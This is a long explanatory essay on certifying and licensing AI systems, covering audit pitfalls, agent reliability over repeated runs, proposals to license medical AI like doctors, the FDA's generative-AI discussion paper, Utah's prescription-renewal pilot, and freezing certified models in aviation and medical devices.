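The German research organisation Fraunhofer publishes a catalogue of criteria that anyone can use, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It works like a detailed questionnaire on six subjects: fairness, human control, transparency, reliability, security and data protection. Assessors use documents and test results to argue that an AI system meets each criterion.

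A detailed certification scheme can still let applicants set the most important number, the level of performance expected of their system. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a scheme they developed with the certification company CertX. It lists 36 objectives for reliability and 105 ways of meeting them. Under one objective, applicants choose their own performance measures, state the performance they expect and justify the choice.

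### What goes wrong in audits

Many of the mistakes that TÜV Austria's auditors report would make a test score look better than it should. Some developers define the domain badly. A typical mistake is to train and test a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland when customers will use it throughout Europe. Another is to imitate difficult operating conditions by applying filters to ordinary images, so that neither the training nor the test includes the real conditions. Auditors also find test sets that are too small to support a confident conclusion.

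Leaked test data is harder to notice. Developers sometimes put frames from the same video into both the training set and the test set, so the model is tested on scenes nearly identical to those it was trained on. They also sometimes adjust all their data together before splitting it, which lets information about the test cases influence the training. Schweighofer and colleagues also describe how a model could appear to recognise birds by their calls when the recordings of each species come from a different source. If one source uses MP3 files and another uses WAV, the model can learn to distinguish the file formats instead of the calls.

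In a well-known medical case, developers building a model to detect pneumonia split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at random by image. Many patients therefore had images in both the training data and the data used to check the model, so the model could score well by recognising individual patients. Its performance dropped when the developers later split the data by patient. A clinic that saw only the first score could not have detected the problem, which is a good reason for an independent body to collect the test cases itself.

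### An experiment in self-certification

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (January 2026), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald report using the Fraunhofer catalogue to certify their own system. The system detects emotion in a viewer's face through a webcam and changes the course of a film accordingly. It was made for an art installation, but the AI Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk.

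They began by rebuilding the original model, which had to choose between anger, fear, calm and surprise. It was right about 54% of the time, but the accuracy figure alone did not show that its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% that an even split among the four emotions would give. The data also had no labels for age, race or sex, so nobody could check whether the model worked equally well across those groups.

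The researchers then built a larger model with more data and added those labels. Its accuracy rose to 68.19%, above their minimum of 60%, and they concluded that it met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. They did not assess the other four subjects, and they state that the result does not amount to compliance with the AI Act.

The new model was right only 45.61% of the time for people aged 70 and over. Autischer and colleagues accepted this because they could not find more training images of older people, who are not the installation's main audience. They add that the problem would have to be solved before the model could be certified for other uses. But older people can still visit art installations, and a certificate that depends on their absence should include that condition.

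The researchers also treat the rise in confidence, from 27% to 78.7%, as an improvement. The old model was right more often than its confidence suggested. The new one seems overconfident, since its confidence is about ten points higher than its accuracy, and a user who relied on that figure would trust the model too much. The catalogue helped the researchers find and fix real weaknesses, but they chose the threshold, ran the test and judged the result themselves.

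### Agents that succeed only some of the time

An image classifier usually labels the same image the same way each time. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a database, and it may complete a task on one attempt but fail at it on the next.

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each run and the runs are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. To have a 90% chance of eight in a row, it would need a 98.7% chance of success on each run.

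A 90% average can also come from an agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. It is just as likely to fail on a randomly chosen task, and a test with one run per task could not distinguish the two agents. But users of the second agent can learn which tasks to avoid, and a certificate can exclude those tasks. Evaluators need to run the same task repeatedly to see the difference.

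Testers need many runs, however. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials and puts its chance of eight successes in a row at 2.2%. If the agent's true success rate is 80% and the runs are independent, the chance is about 17%. The lower figure is the share of all possible groups of eight among the ten trials that contain no failure. The same formula gives 20% for 9 successes and zero for 7, so ten trials are far too few for a useful estimate.

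### Does reliability rise with capability?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They assessed four aspects of each agent's behaviour:

- *Consistency*: whether it gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness*: whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the request, a tool fails or data arrives in a different format.
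- *Predictability*: whether its stated confidence matches its actual success.
- *Safety*: how often it breaks rules, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm that could do.

The researchers tested AI agents on 165 general research tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also tried five rewordings of each request and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

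They found that reliability had improved only slightly in two years, even though accuracy had risen steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach a task.

The study's overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, which is different from the probability of doing a task correctly. An agent gets full marks for consistency of results on a task if it either succeeds every time or fails every time. Safety is scored separately so that good averages cannot hide rare disasters. Princeton's online dashboard for the study, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives the scores for each model. The table compares an early model with a recent one, using figures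 from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* and *Agent: GPT-5.5* pages, which both appear to be for the airline tasks.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.89 |

A model that fails four times out of five therefore scores 0.70 for reliability. Most of the later improvement comes from predictability, which partly reflects accuracy. An agent that always claimed to be certain would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so it would improve on this measure simply by making fewer mistakes.

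Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability, even as models become more capable. They accept that a model that never failed would make separate measurements unnecessary, but current agents do fail, and two agents with equal accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are. How much this matters depends on the use. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a helpful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

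Results for newer models are more encouraging. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (August 2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46% of single runs, and its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row on a task averaged 12%. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra scored 58% and 47%, so repeated success rose much more than single-run success. Other models remained erratic. Kimi-K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was 18%.

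In November, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reported a similar contrast on difficult programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once in five attempts, and GPT-6 Astra solved 36. But Astra solved 15 tasks on all five attempts, while Opus solved 9. A programmer who can check several solutions and pick the best would do better with Opus, while Astra suits someone who needs the first answer to be right.

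Even a perfect score over a few runs is weak evidence that a system can do a task reliably. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 every time. By the failure-free formula, five successes in a row rule out only failure probabilities above 45%, and 20 rule out those above 14%. Certifying one important task, such as issuing refunds, would take hundreds of runs with realistic variations.

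### What to sample from a general-purpose model

All these tests need a population of cases to sample from. For a scratch detector, that population is the parts the factory makes. A general-purpose chatbot can receive any text on any subject, and nobody can predict what a random request will look like next year. A failure probability measured on one mixture of requests may be a poor estimate of how often the chatbot will fail for a user with different needs.

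Nessler and colleagues accept much of this objection. They think a tester could certify how a chatbot responds to typical first requests, but not how it behaves later in the conversation. Users who dislike an answer rephrase the question, and some search for an answer that the chatbot should not give. Results from a random sample of ordinary requests do not predict how well the chatbot will withstand such a search.

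One reply is to certify a product for a named task rather than certify the general-purpose model it uses. Suppose a bank uses such a model to answer customers' questions about account fees. The bank has records of these questions, so a tester can sample them and have staff judge the model's answers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a similar approach for financial agents. Testers would set minimum results before the test runs begin, report each measure separately, and add runs where results vary or mistakes could be costly.

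The bank can also narrow the domain by having the product refuse questions on other subjects, but the filter that does this needs its own test. TÜV Austria requires developers to list the kinds of unsuitable input they expect and to measure on separate samples how often the system detects them. The bank's certificate would then state how often the product answers fee questions correctly and how often it wrongly accepts other questions.

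A certificate that names the task can still be badly misleading if the test leaves out the difficulties of the real setting. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gave agents the same tasks with and without added hazards in their surroundings. The average score of the five models that did best without hazards fell from 92.9% to 46.3% when hazards were added. More of the loss came from tasks that the agents could no longer complete on any attempt than from tasks that they completed only sometimes. The ranking also changed, with GPT-6 Astra moving from fifth place to first.

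Some products also have a task almost as broad as the model itself. "Write and repair software for this company" covers thousands of different jobs, and next year's may not resemble last year's. A tester can sample recent jobs, but the certificate then needs an expiry date or a rule for detecting when the work has changed. Each certificate also covers only one product, so when a provider replaces a model that 100 products use, all 100 need new tests.

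## The case for licensing AI as professionals are licensed

A general-purpose chatbot is hard to certify by testing because nobody can list the requests it will receive. The same is true of doctors. A family doctor may see a rash, a depressed teenager and a heart attack in one morning, and no examiner can test every case in advance. Examiners also can't look inside a doctor's head to check how they reached a diagnosis. Society still relies on doctors because they pass examinations, practise under supervision, keep up with new treatments and can lose their licences for bad work. Some doctors and health-policy researchers would put medical AI through the same stages.

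Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, note that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools under its rules for medical devices, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. Those rules work best when one manufacturer makes a tool for one job, such as classifying lung lesions. A newer product may interpret lab results, suggest antibiotic doses and answer patients' messages, according to a summary of the article by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. One company may have built the underlying model, another adapted it and a third supplied the add-ons, so it is unclear who answers to the regulator. Bressman and colleagues see a parallel with the late 19th century, when Americans worried about quack remedies and unevenly trained doctors, and licensing was part of the response.

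Licensing widens a decision-maker's authority in steps as evidence comes in. It is a way to handle any decision-maker that is too general to test completely, so the argument does not require AI to think as a doctor does. Licensing also combines several of the views in this debate, since the examination is a test before release and the supervised period produces a short track record.

### Three proposals

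Three groups have developed the idea for medicine. One is Bressman and colleagues. Another is Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard, whose plan Craven (2026) describes in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*. The third is Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, who published *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* in April 2026.

| | Bressman and colleagues | Patel and Blumenthal | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel |
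|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants the licence | Ideally a new federal digital licensing board, with roles for the FDA and state medical boards | The FDA, or a national review board with public and private members | A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the US health department |
| Examination | "AI national boards" for each listed skill | The certification examinations that clinicians take | All three steps of the US medical licensing examination and any relevant specialty examinations, with scores at or above the human median |
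| Supervised practice | A pilot in accredited health systems | Work under expert clinicians, as in a residency | A set number of patients in the clinic that will use the AI, with clinicians reviewing the cases |
| Keeping the licence | Yearly tests on updated questions, and reports on results with patients | Retraining and recertification over time | Renewal every one or two years, and continuous monitoring |

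In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gives the example of a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors. An AI system that had passed the examinations would see patients there while clinicians reviewed its work. If it did well, it would receive a licence for certain tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, but it could not prescribe without a clinician, and it would hand over any case that looked serious. Bergman argues that AI which only helps existing doctors work faster cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, and that only systems that handle some care with little or no supervision would add enough capacity.

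The examination would probably stop few of today's leading models. As early as 2023, Microsoft researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-4 beat the pass mark on practice questions for the US licensing examination by more than 20 points. Most of the new evidence would therefore have to come from supervised practice, and its strength depends on how many patients the system sees. By the failure-free formula, 299 consultations without a serious error support the claim that such errors occur in at most 1 in 100 consultations. A busy clinic could complete that many in a few weeks, but an error that occurs once in 10,000 consultations would almost certainly not appear among them.

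Supervisors also have to notice the errors. Chevon Rariy, a doctor who sits on the FDA's advisory committee for digital health, told Craven that clinicians are already overstretched and cannot realistically audit everything an AI system produces. If tired supervisors approved nearly everything during an AI's residency, its record would be clean even if it had made many errors.

The groups differ on how widely a licence should apply. Bressman and colleagues would give a model a general licence, then let each hospital decide which of the licensed tasks it may do there. The hospital could withdraw that permission if results fell below a set level. This copies the way hospitals decide which operations a surgeon may perform. Bergman's group would tie the licence itself to the setting. Both plans require local evidence, which a national examination cannot provide, but Bressman and colleagues' plan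 depends more on how well each hospital checks the model.

The proposals also treat liability differently. Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and the hospital liable when the AI has a restricted licence or does high-risk work. Developers would become liable as the AI gained more autonomy, for example in lower-risk tasks. That seems fair, since whoever makes the decision bears the blame, but it gives developers a reason to keep a supervisor in name only. Bergman says the institution using the AI should carry real responsibility. Patel and Blumenthal focus on competence and call their plan an oversight mechanism, not a regulatory scheme.

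Each American state licenses its own doctors, but an AI developer would not want to apply for 50 separate licenses. Bressman and colleagues would therefore leave assessment before release to the FDA and have state boards handle complaints and discipline. Bergman wants Congress to make federal certification binding on the states but let them keep control of matters such as supervision and insurance coverage.

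### The FDA's competency assessment

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that applies some of these ideas to medical devices built on generative AI (models that produce text or other content). The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it proposes no change in policy. The FDA also leaves open whether it already has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. It took comments until October 19.

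The fullest public summary is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices approved. The FDA would require more evidence for devices that act more independently and could do more harm with a wrong answer. A system that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would need less evidence than one that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A device that only gives advice can also need a lot of evidence, such as a chatbot that tells a patient how to adjust an insulin dose.

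The assessment would begin with *benchmarking*, which means running large numbers of test cases without involving patients. The FDA lists ten elements and would choose among them based on the device's use and risk.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | Sends urgent cases for help in time, without sending everyone to hospital |
| Safety | Keeping to its role | Resists manipulation and does not wander into other tasks, but does not refuse proper requests |
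| Safety | Knowing its limits | Admits uncertainty and defers to a clinician; false confidence is a failure |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Follows current guidelines and catches drug interactions |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Asks follow-up questions and does not settle on a diagnosis too soon |
| Clinical skill | Calculation | Adjusts doses for weight or kidney function, converts units and spots impossible values |
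| Clinical skill | Communication | Uses language the patient understands and does not pressure anyone |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Gives sound answers when testers repeat, reword or reorder a request |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Works for people with different accents, dialects and levels of literacy |
| Agents | Acting with tools | Notices when a tool fails and asks a person before doing anything irreversible |

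Examiners do not test medical students on some of these things. For example, they can assume that a student will give the same diagnosis when the symptoms come in a different order. The FDA has already adjusted the comparison with doctors in this respect.

The agency would test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, not just the foundation model. Testers would have to set their methods and pass marks beforehand. The judges would need to be independent of both the company seeking approval and the model's developer. They could include another language model if it were equally independent. That would make large tests much cheaper, but the judging model may have learned the same mistake as the tested model from similar training data, and would then mark a wrong answer as right.

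The next stage is *clinical confirmation*. The FDA describes five forms, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. Retrospective evaluation: testers run the device on information from past patients.
2. Shadow deployment: the device runs alongside real care, but clinicians and patients do not see its output.
3. Standardised patients: trained actors play patients and consult the device.
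4. Clinician adjudication: clinicians judge the device's work on real cases, sometimes without knowing that a device produced it.
5. A prospective study: researchers follow patients from the start, sometimes in a randomised trial.

A low-risk device might need only the earlier forms. Shadow deployment can run thousands of real cases through the device without endangering anyone, but it suits an X-ray reader better than a chatbot. If a chatbot would have asked about chest pain, the patient never sees the question, so nobody learns where the conversation would have gone.

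Someone then has to decide what counts as good enough. The FDA suggests comparing many devices with either the consensus of "a panel of qualified clinicians" or "a median clinician in practice", in a passage quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*. The choice can determine whether a device passes. Suppose a panel agrees on the right answer to 1,000 cases, a median clinician matches it on 850 and a device on 870. The device does better than the median clinician but still gets 130 cases wrong by the panel's standard. The median seems the fairer test where the device would replace an ordinary clinician. It is less useful for showing whether some of the 130 errors are ones that hardly any doctor would make, so a regulator would need to count dangerous errors separately.

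The paper also raises the questions of whether closer monitoring could justify accepting less evidence before release and how to handle a vendor's changes to the underlying model. Later sections take up both.

### Do examinations and recertification predict better care from doctors?

Licensing AI systems as doctors are licensed makes more sense if doctors' examination results predict how their patients fare. The best evidence that they do is a 2024 *JAMA* study of nearly 7,000 newly trained American hospital doctors by Bradley Gray and colleagues. It compared the doctors' examination results with the outcomes of about 455,000 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the certification examination had 8% lower odds of dying within a week, and 9% lower odds of returning to hospital within a week,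 than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter.

The ratings that supervisors gave the same doctors at the end of their residencies showed no such link. This is a problem for the AI proposals, which rely on supervised practice to reveal what an examination misses. It suggests that a supervisor's general impression is weak evidence, and that an AI residency should count errors and patient outcomes instead. It does not show that residency is useless, since every doctor in the study had completed one and had presumably learned a great deal from it.

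Some evidence also supports examinations with actors. In 2007, Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues reported on 3,424 Canadian doctors who had taken a national clinical skills examination in which actors played the patients. Doctors with low marks for communication later received more complaints. The FDA's third form of clinical confirmation is similar to this examination.

The evidence for recertification is weaker. The American Board of Internal Medicine stopped granting lifelong certificates in 1990, so only doctors certified after the change had to requalify. In a 2014 study, Gray and colleagues compared doctors certified in 1989 with those certified in 1991. The requirement had no detectable effect on the number of hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented, although the costs of care grew slightly less under it. The same year, John Hayes and colleagues compared 105 doctors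 at four veterans' hospitals on ten measures of quality and found no significant difference between those with lifelong certificates and those with time-limited ones.

A later study by Gray's group was more favourable. Among doctors who first certified in 1991, those who kept their certification up to date were somewhat more likely to give patients recommended tests, such as regular blood tests for diabetes. Conscientious doctors may be more likely to recertify and to order the tests, so recertification may not have caused the difference. Gray also works for the board that sells the certification.

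These studies suggest that a good initial examination identifies somewhat better doctors, but that requiring established doctors to recertify has little clear benefit. Recertification may be more useful for AI, because a model's abilities can change overnight, while a doctor's usually change slowly between certificates.

### Where software differs from a doctor

Examinations work for people because someone who knows one part of a subject usually knows the related parts. A candidate who can manage a difficult case of kidney failure can almost certainly convert grams to milligrams, so examiners need not test it. AI systems have less predictable gaps. A model may answer a hard question and then fail on an easier one, or on the same question in different words. A given score therefore predicts a model's performance outside the examination less reliably than it predicts a doctor's.

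Supporters of licensing can reply that software can take a much longer exam than a person can. A doctor answers a few hundred questions in a day, while a model can answer many thousands, each in several wordings, and testers can add questions for every new kind of failure they discover. This is a real advantage, but only for weaknesses that someone has thought to test. Training data may also include public test questions, as the FDA acknowledges.

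Copying creates a different risk, because every copy of an AI model has the same gaps. Suppose each of 1,000 doctors independently has a 5% chance of missing a newly discovered drug interaction. About 50 will miss it, and it would be very surprising if 100 did. If 1,000 clinics instead use the same AI model, which also has a 5% chance of missing the interaction, the expected number of clinics that miss it is still 50, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. A second opinion from another doctor would probably alert a patient to a danger the first doctor missed, but it won't help if it comes from another clinic that uses the same model.

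Copies also make rare errors easier to find and correct. If a problem arises once in 10,000 consultations, a doctor with 4,000 consultations a year would meet it about every two and a half years and might never recognise a pattern, whereas it would arise about once a day in a service with 10,000 daily consultations. When engineers find a remedy, they can give it to every clinic at once, but a new warning can take years to reach every doctor. This advantage depends on someone collecting the reports and recognising the errors, which is why all three proposals include oversight after the licence.

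Suspending a doctor stops that person from doing more harm, and the threat of suspension makes other doctors more careful. Only the first effect carries over directly to AI, because software can't be deterred, though the company that makes it can fear losing sales. Bressman and colleagues propose sanctions that suit software, including compulsory fixes, extra safeguards and a public database of disciplined models. Suspending a model used at 500 rural clinics may leave many people with no care at all, whereas suspending one doctor inconveniences only that doctor's patients. Regulators might therefore hesitate to act, especially where the AI has replaced doctors who have since moved away.

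The hardest difference concerns retraining. A doctor who takes a course on new diabetes drugs does not forget how to treat asthma, but retraining a model to improve its advice on diabetes may also change its answers about asthma, its tone, or how readily it tells people to go to hospital. Licensing relies on the holder remaining roughly the same between examinations. At the pace of the "deepseek-chat" releases described earlier, a model would change about six times between annual tests.

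One remedy is to license a particular version and require the examination to be repeated after every change. The automated part could be repeated easily, perhaps overnight, but the supervised part would take much longer. If clinicians spent 15 minutes on each of 299 cases, one round of review would take about 75 hours for a single task and about 750 hours for a system licensed for ten. A regulator would have to either count some of the old clinical evidence towards the new version or accept slower updates. How much of it should count is an empirical question that can't be settled by comparing AI systems with doctors.

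### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has tried a form of supervised practice without a licensing system. In January 2026 the state allowed the company Doctronic to test a chatbot that renews prescriptions, under a programme that relaxes some rules for AI trials. JBizNews' *AI doctors should be licensed. Here's a framework to do that* reports that the chatbot evaluates patients and recommends renewals for nearly 200 drugs for chronic conditions, and that the state planned to phase out doctors' review of each case. Politico reported at the launch that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs before the AI handled that class alone.

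Under the failure-free formula, 250 correct renewals in a row would support an upper limit of about 1.2% on the error rate for that class, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were that high, 10,000 further renewals would include about 120 errors. Many might be harmless, such as renewing a drug a month before a routine check-up. Others might be serious, and a 1.2% limit on all errors combined is of little use for judging the worst of them. The calculation also assumes that the first 250 patients resemble later ones and that the reviewing doctors recognise every mistake.

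Doctronic has published accuracy figures, but for a different task. Its paper *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (2025) compared the system with human clinicians in 500 online urgent-care consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. The treatment plans were therefore inconsistent in four cases, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.8%. The company made the comparison itself, and agreement with one clinician does not prove that the plan was right.

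Renewals also have their own risks. A patient may have developed kidney disease since the last prescription, or stopped taking the drug months ago without telling anyone. The main task is to find out what has changed, and a good record on sore throats and rashes doesn't show that a system can do this. In July, the *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), from the consumer group Public Citizen and other signatories, objected that there was little independent evidence that such systems could safely renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. It added that a patient harmed by one might struggle to find out who was responsible.

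Utah's Medical Licensing Board said it learned of the pilot only after the launch. It called for an immediate suspension, warning that going ahead without proper clinical oversight "potentially places Utah citizens at risk". In July, the Associated Press reported that doctors were still wary of the programme. According to Penn LDI, Utah has a new law that allows AI to prescribe some drugs.

Supporters of licensing can fairly object that the pilot lacked parts of their proposal, namely a common examination and a body with medical expertise that decides when supervision may end. According to slides on the State of Utah's public-meeting website, no regulatory category exists for systems that behave like supervised or partly independent practitioners, and nobody has settled their scope of practice or liability. But the pilot also shows that a state can easily adopt the least demanding part of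 the model, a short period of supervision, and leave out the rest.

### Who or what should hold the licence

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, opposes treating AI as a doctor. *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the AMA's delegates voted that AI tools should work within a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician. In November the AMA announced a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician.

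The association does accept a narrower kind of licence. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, quotes a framework the association published in October, which states that AI should earn clinical authority "through evidence" and keep it through demonstrated performance. A footnote explains that licensure means permission for an AI system to work in a defined clinical role, as distinct from a licence to practise medicine. A separate paper on liability divides responsibility by what each party controls. It holds developers responsible for the AI's design, health systems for where and how they use it, and doctors for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise.

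The association's distinction has a practical basis, even though doctors, as its critics point out, have an economic interest in keeping AI out of their profession. A doctor's licence covers nearly all of medicine because years of training make it likely that the doctor knows when to call a specialist. Nobody has comparable grounds for trusting an AI system on tasks it hasn't been tested on. Public Citizen also objects on moral grounds that software takes on no professional duties, and it wants a licensed clinician to remain accountable for every diagnosis and prescription.

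The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the software company Palantir, takes nearly the opposite view. Its model bill for state legislatures, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would create a new class of healthcare provider. A company would hold the licence and could offer AI that diagnoses and prescribes without a person reviewing each case. The institute argues that people will use AI for medical help whatever the law says, so states should bring it into the health system, where patients can have insurance and a right to human review. It adds that waiting lists and closed rural hospitals already do harm, and that nurse practitioners also won their role through supervised practice.

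Under the bill, a company would first get a two-year provisional licence. It would graduate from this licence if its service performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". The state would have 90 days to decide on a complete application. Bihorac explains that in the September version, a company that received no decision by then would automatically get its provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. The deadline protects applicants from indefinite delay, but a licence granted because the state missed it would not certify the system, since the state would not have found that it meets any standard.

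Other provisions favour approval. The governor would choose all nine members of an advisory board, which would need a two-thirds vote to support any rule that materially restricts what the AI may do, so any four members could block one. The bill caps some damages during the trial period. It also appears to exempt AI that only advises patients about chronic conditions and leaves the decision to them. A chatbot that suggests a new insulin dose could then escape licensing, although the FDA's paper places that advice near the top of its risk scale. Earlier versions of the bill, introduced in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, did not pass.

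Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, avoid the question of whether AI is a practitioner by attaching permission to each combination of a task and an action. They set out five levels:

- A0: the AI supplies information.
- A1: it gives advice.
- A2: it prepares an action, such as a prescription, which a person must approve in that case.
- A3: it carries out limited actions without approval in each case.
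- A4: it manages care over time and can adapt what it does.

The same product can have different levels for different work. It might renew a blood-pressure drug at A3, but change a dose only at A2 and handle anything involving opioids only at A1. In Utah, a class of drugs would move from A2 to A3 when doctors stopped approving each renewal. Liu and Liu would require a written argument linking each permission to evidence from the place of use, and would lower the level if the supporting conditions failed. They present greater autonomy as optional, so a hospital could keep a system at A2 indefinitely. The scheme fits the uneven abilities of AI better than a single licence does, but a product with 200 functions would need many decisions. Liu and Liu also say that others still have to test whether assessors would agree on the levels.

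State medical boards may have to choose among these designs. Their national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards, set up a working group in May to draft recommendations (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). In December it called for tighter oversight and accountability for AI that delivers medical services, including diagnosis and prescription renewals. *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026) describes the aim as doctor-level standards. The recommendations take effect only where state boards adopt them, so a company could face strict rules in one state and get a licence automatically in another.

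## The case for freezing a system once it is certified

People who favour freezing argue that a licence for one version of a model is useful only while that version keeps running. Test results are evidence about the version that was tested, not a changed one. Levy and Perl, like TÜV Austria's auditors, accept this when they require a new test after an update. Freezing adds the rule that the certified version stays in use, unaltered, until its replacement has passed.

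The argument is stronger for neural networks than for most software. An engineer who changes how a program prints invoices can often show that the tax calculation never uses the altered lines. Retraining a network changes the numbers behind all its answers. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained image models several times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used to start training. The models scored almost equally well on ordinary test images but differed much more on blurred or distorted ones. An assessor who had certified one model and compared it with the others only by average score on ordinary images would have missed this difference.

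### Trained models in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach to machine learning in a March 2024 concept paper. The paper covers only models that are "frozen" when the agency approves them, not systems that keep learning in service. It is a step toward formal rules and is not yet binding.

Ending the training is only part of freezing a model, because the file that comes out of training is rarely what runs in an aircraft. Engineers convert it for a small onboard computer, often by rounding its numbers or removing connections that contribute little. Suppose a runway detector reports a runway when its score reaches 0.5. If rounding moves one score from 0.5003 to 0.4998, the detector misses that runway. EASA therefore expects the company to:

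1. Describe the trained model and keep its data, code and settings under version control, so that someone could reproduce it.
2. Identify every conversion after training and check how it affects the model's behaviour.
3. Assess whether differences between the training computers and those used for verification could alter the results.
4. Run the converted model on the test data again, and check that it stays stable and copes with adverse conditions.

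Even a frozen model does not qualify for the most critical work. Aviation software is graded by the harm its failure could do, with grade A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA will not at first accept learned components in grades A or B, because there is no agreement yet on how to meet some of the hardest objectives. Models that learn from unlabelled data must start in grade D, where a failure has only minor effects.

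Later changes fall under the general rules for certified aircraft, which EASA's *21.A.90A Scope* sets out with the agency's guidance. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness, and every other change is major. An approved design company can generally sign off minor changes itself, while major ones usually go to EASA. The guidance lists seven conditions that make a change major, and three of them would catch many retrained models:

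- The company wants to show compliance by a method that EASA has not accepted for that kind of change.
- The change calls for a considerable amount of new evidence, or for a considerable re-evaluation of the old.
- The change affects a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

EASA wrote these conditions for wings, cabins and conventional software, and it says in its concept paper that AI may need its own guidance. An engineer can often judge from the drawings whether a change to a mechanical part will matter. But if the company adds even 2% more images to a bird detector's training data, it can learn the effect only by testing the new model. To find out whether the change is minor, it may therefore have to do much of the work that a major change requires.

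The rules are still developing. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists a November 2025 proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 the agency released a proposed third issue of the concept paper. According to EASA's announcement, it adds advanced automation, where no person may be present, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Reinforcement learning can stop before approval, like any other training, so including it does not by itself allow models that keep learning in flight.

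### Locked algorithms in medicine

The FDA began similarly. Its April 2019 discussion paper said that the AI devices authorised so far had typically used locked algorithms, which give the same result each time they receive the same input and do not change with use. One was IDx-DR, authorised in April 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs without a specialist reading them. In a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, the software correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. If the company had then retrained the software on its mistakes, those percentages would have been measured on a version no longer on sale.

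Makers could still change a locked device. FDA guidance from 2017 required makers that had used the agency's most common route to market to apply again if a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning‐based software as a medical device* objects that separate reviews give up a main attraction of machine learning, a model's ability to improve as data accumulate.

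The same paper studies what happens if approval becomes too easy. Suppose a new version passes if it is at most one percentage point less accurate than the previous one. Ten updates could then lower a device's accuracy from 95% to 85% even if every one passed. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Comparing every new version with the one first certified would limit the total loss to about one point, so a regulator has a reason to keep a frozen copy of that first version even if it allows frequent updates.

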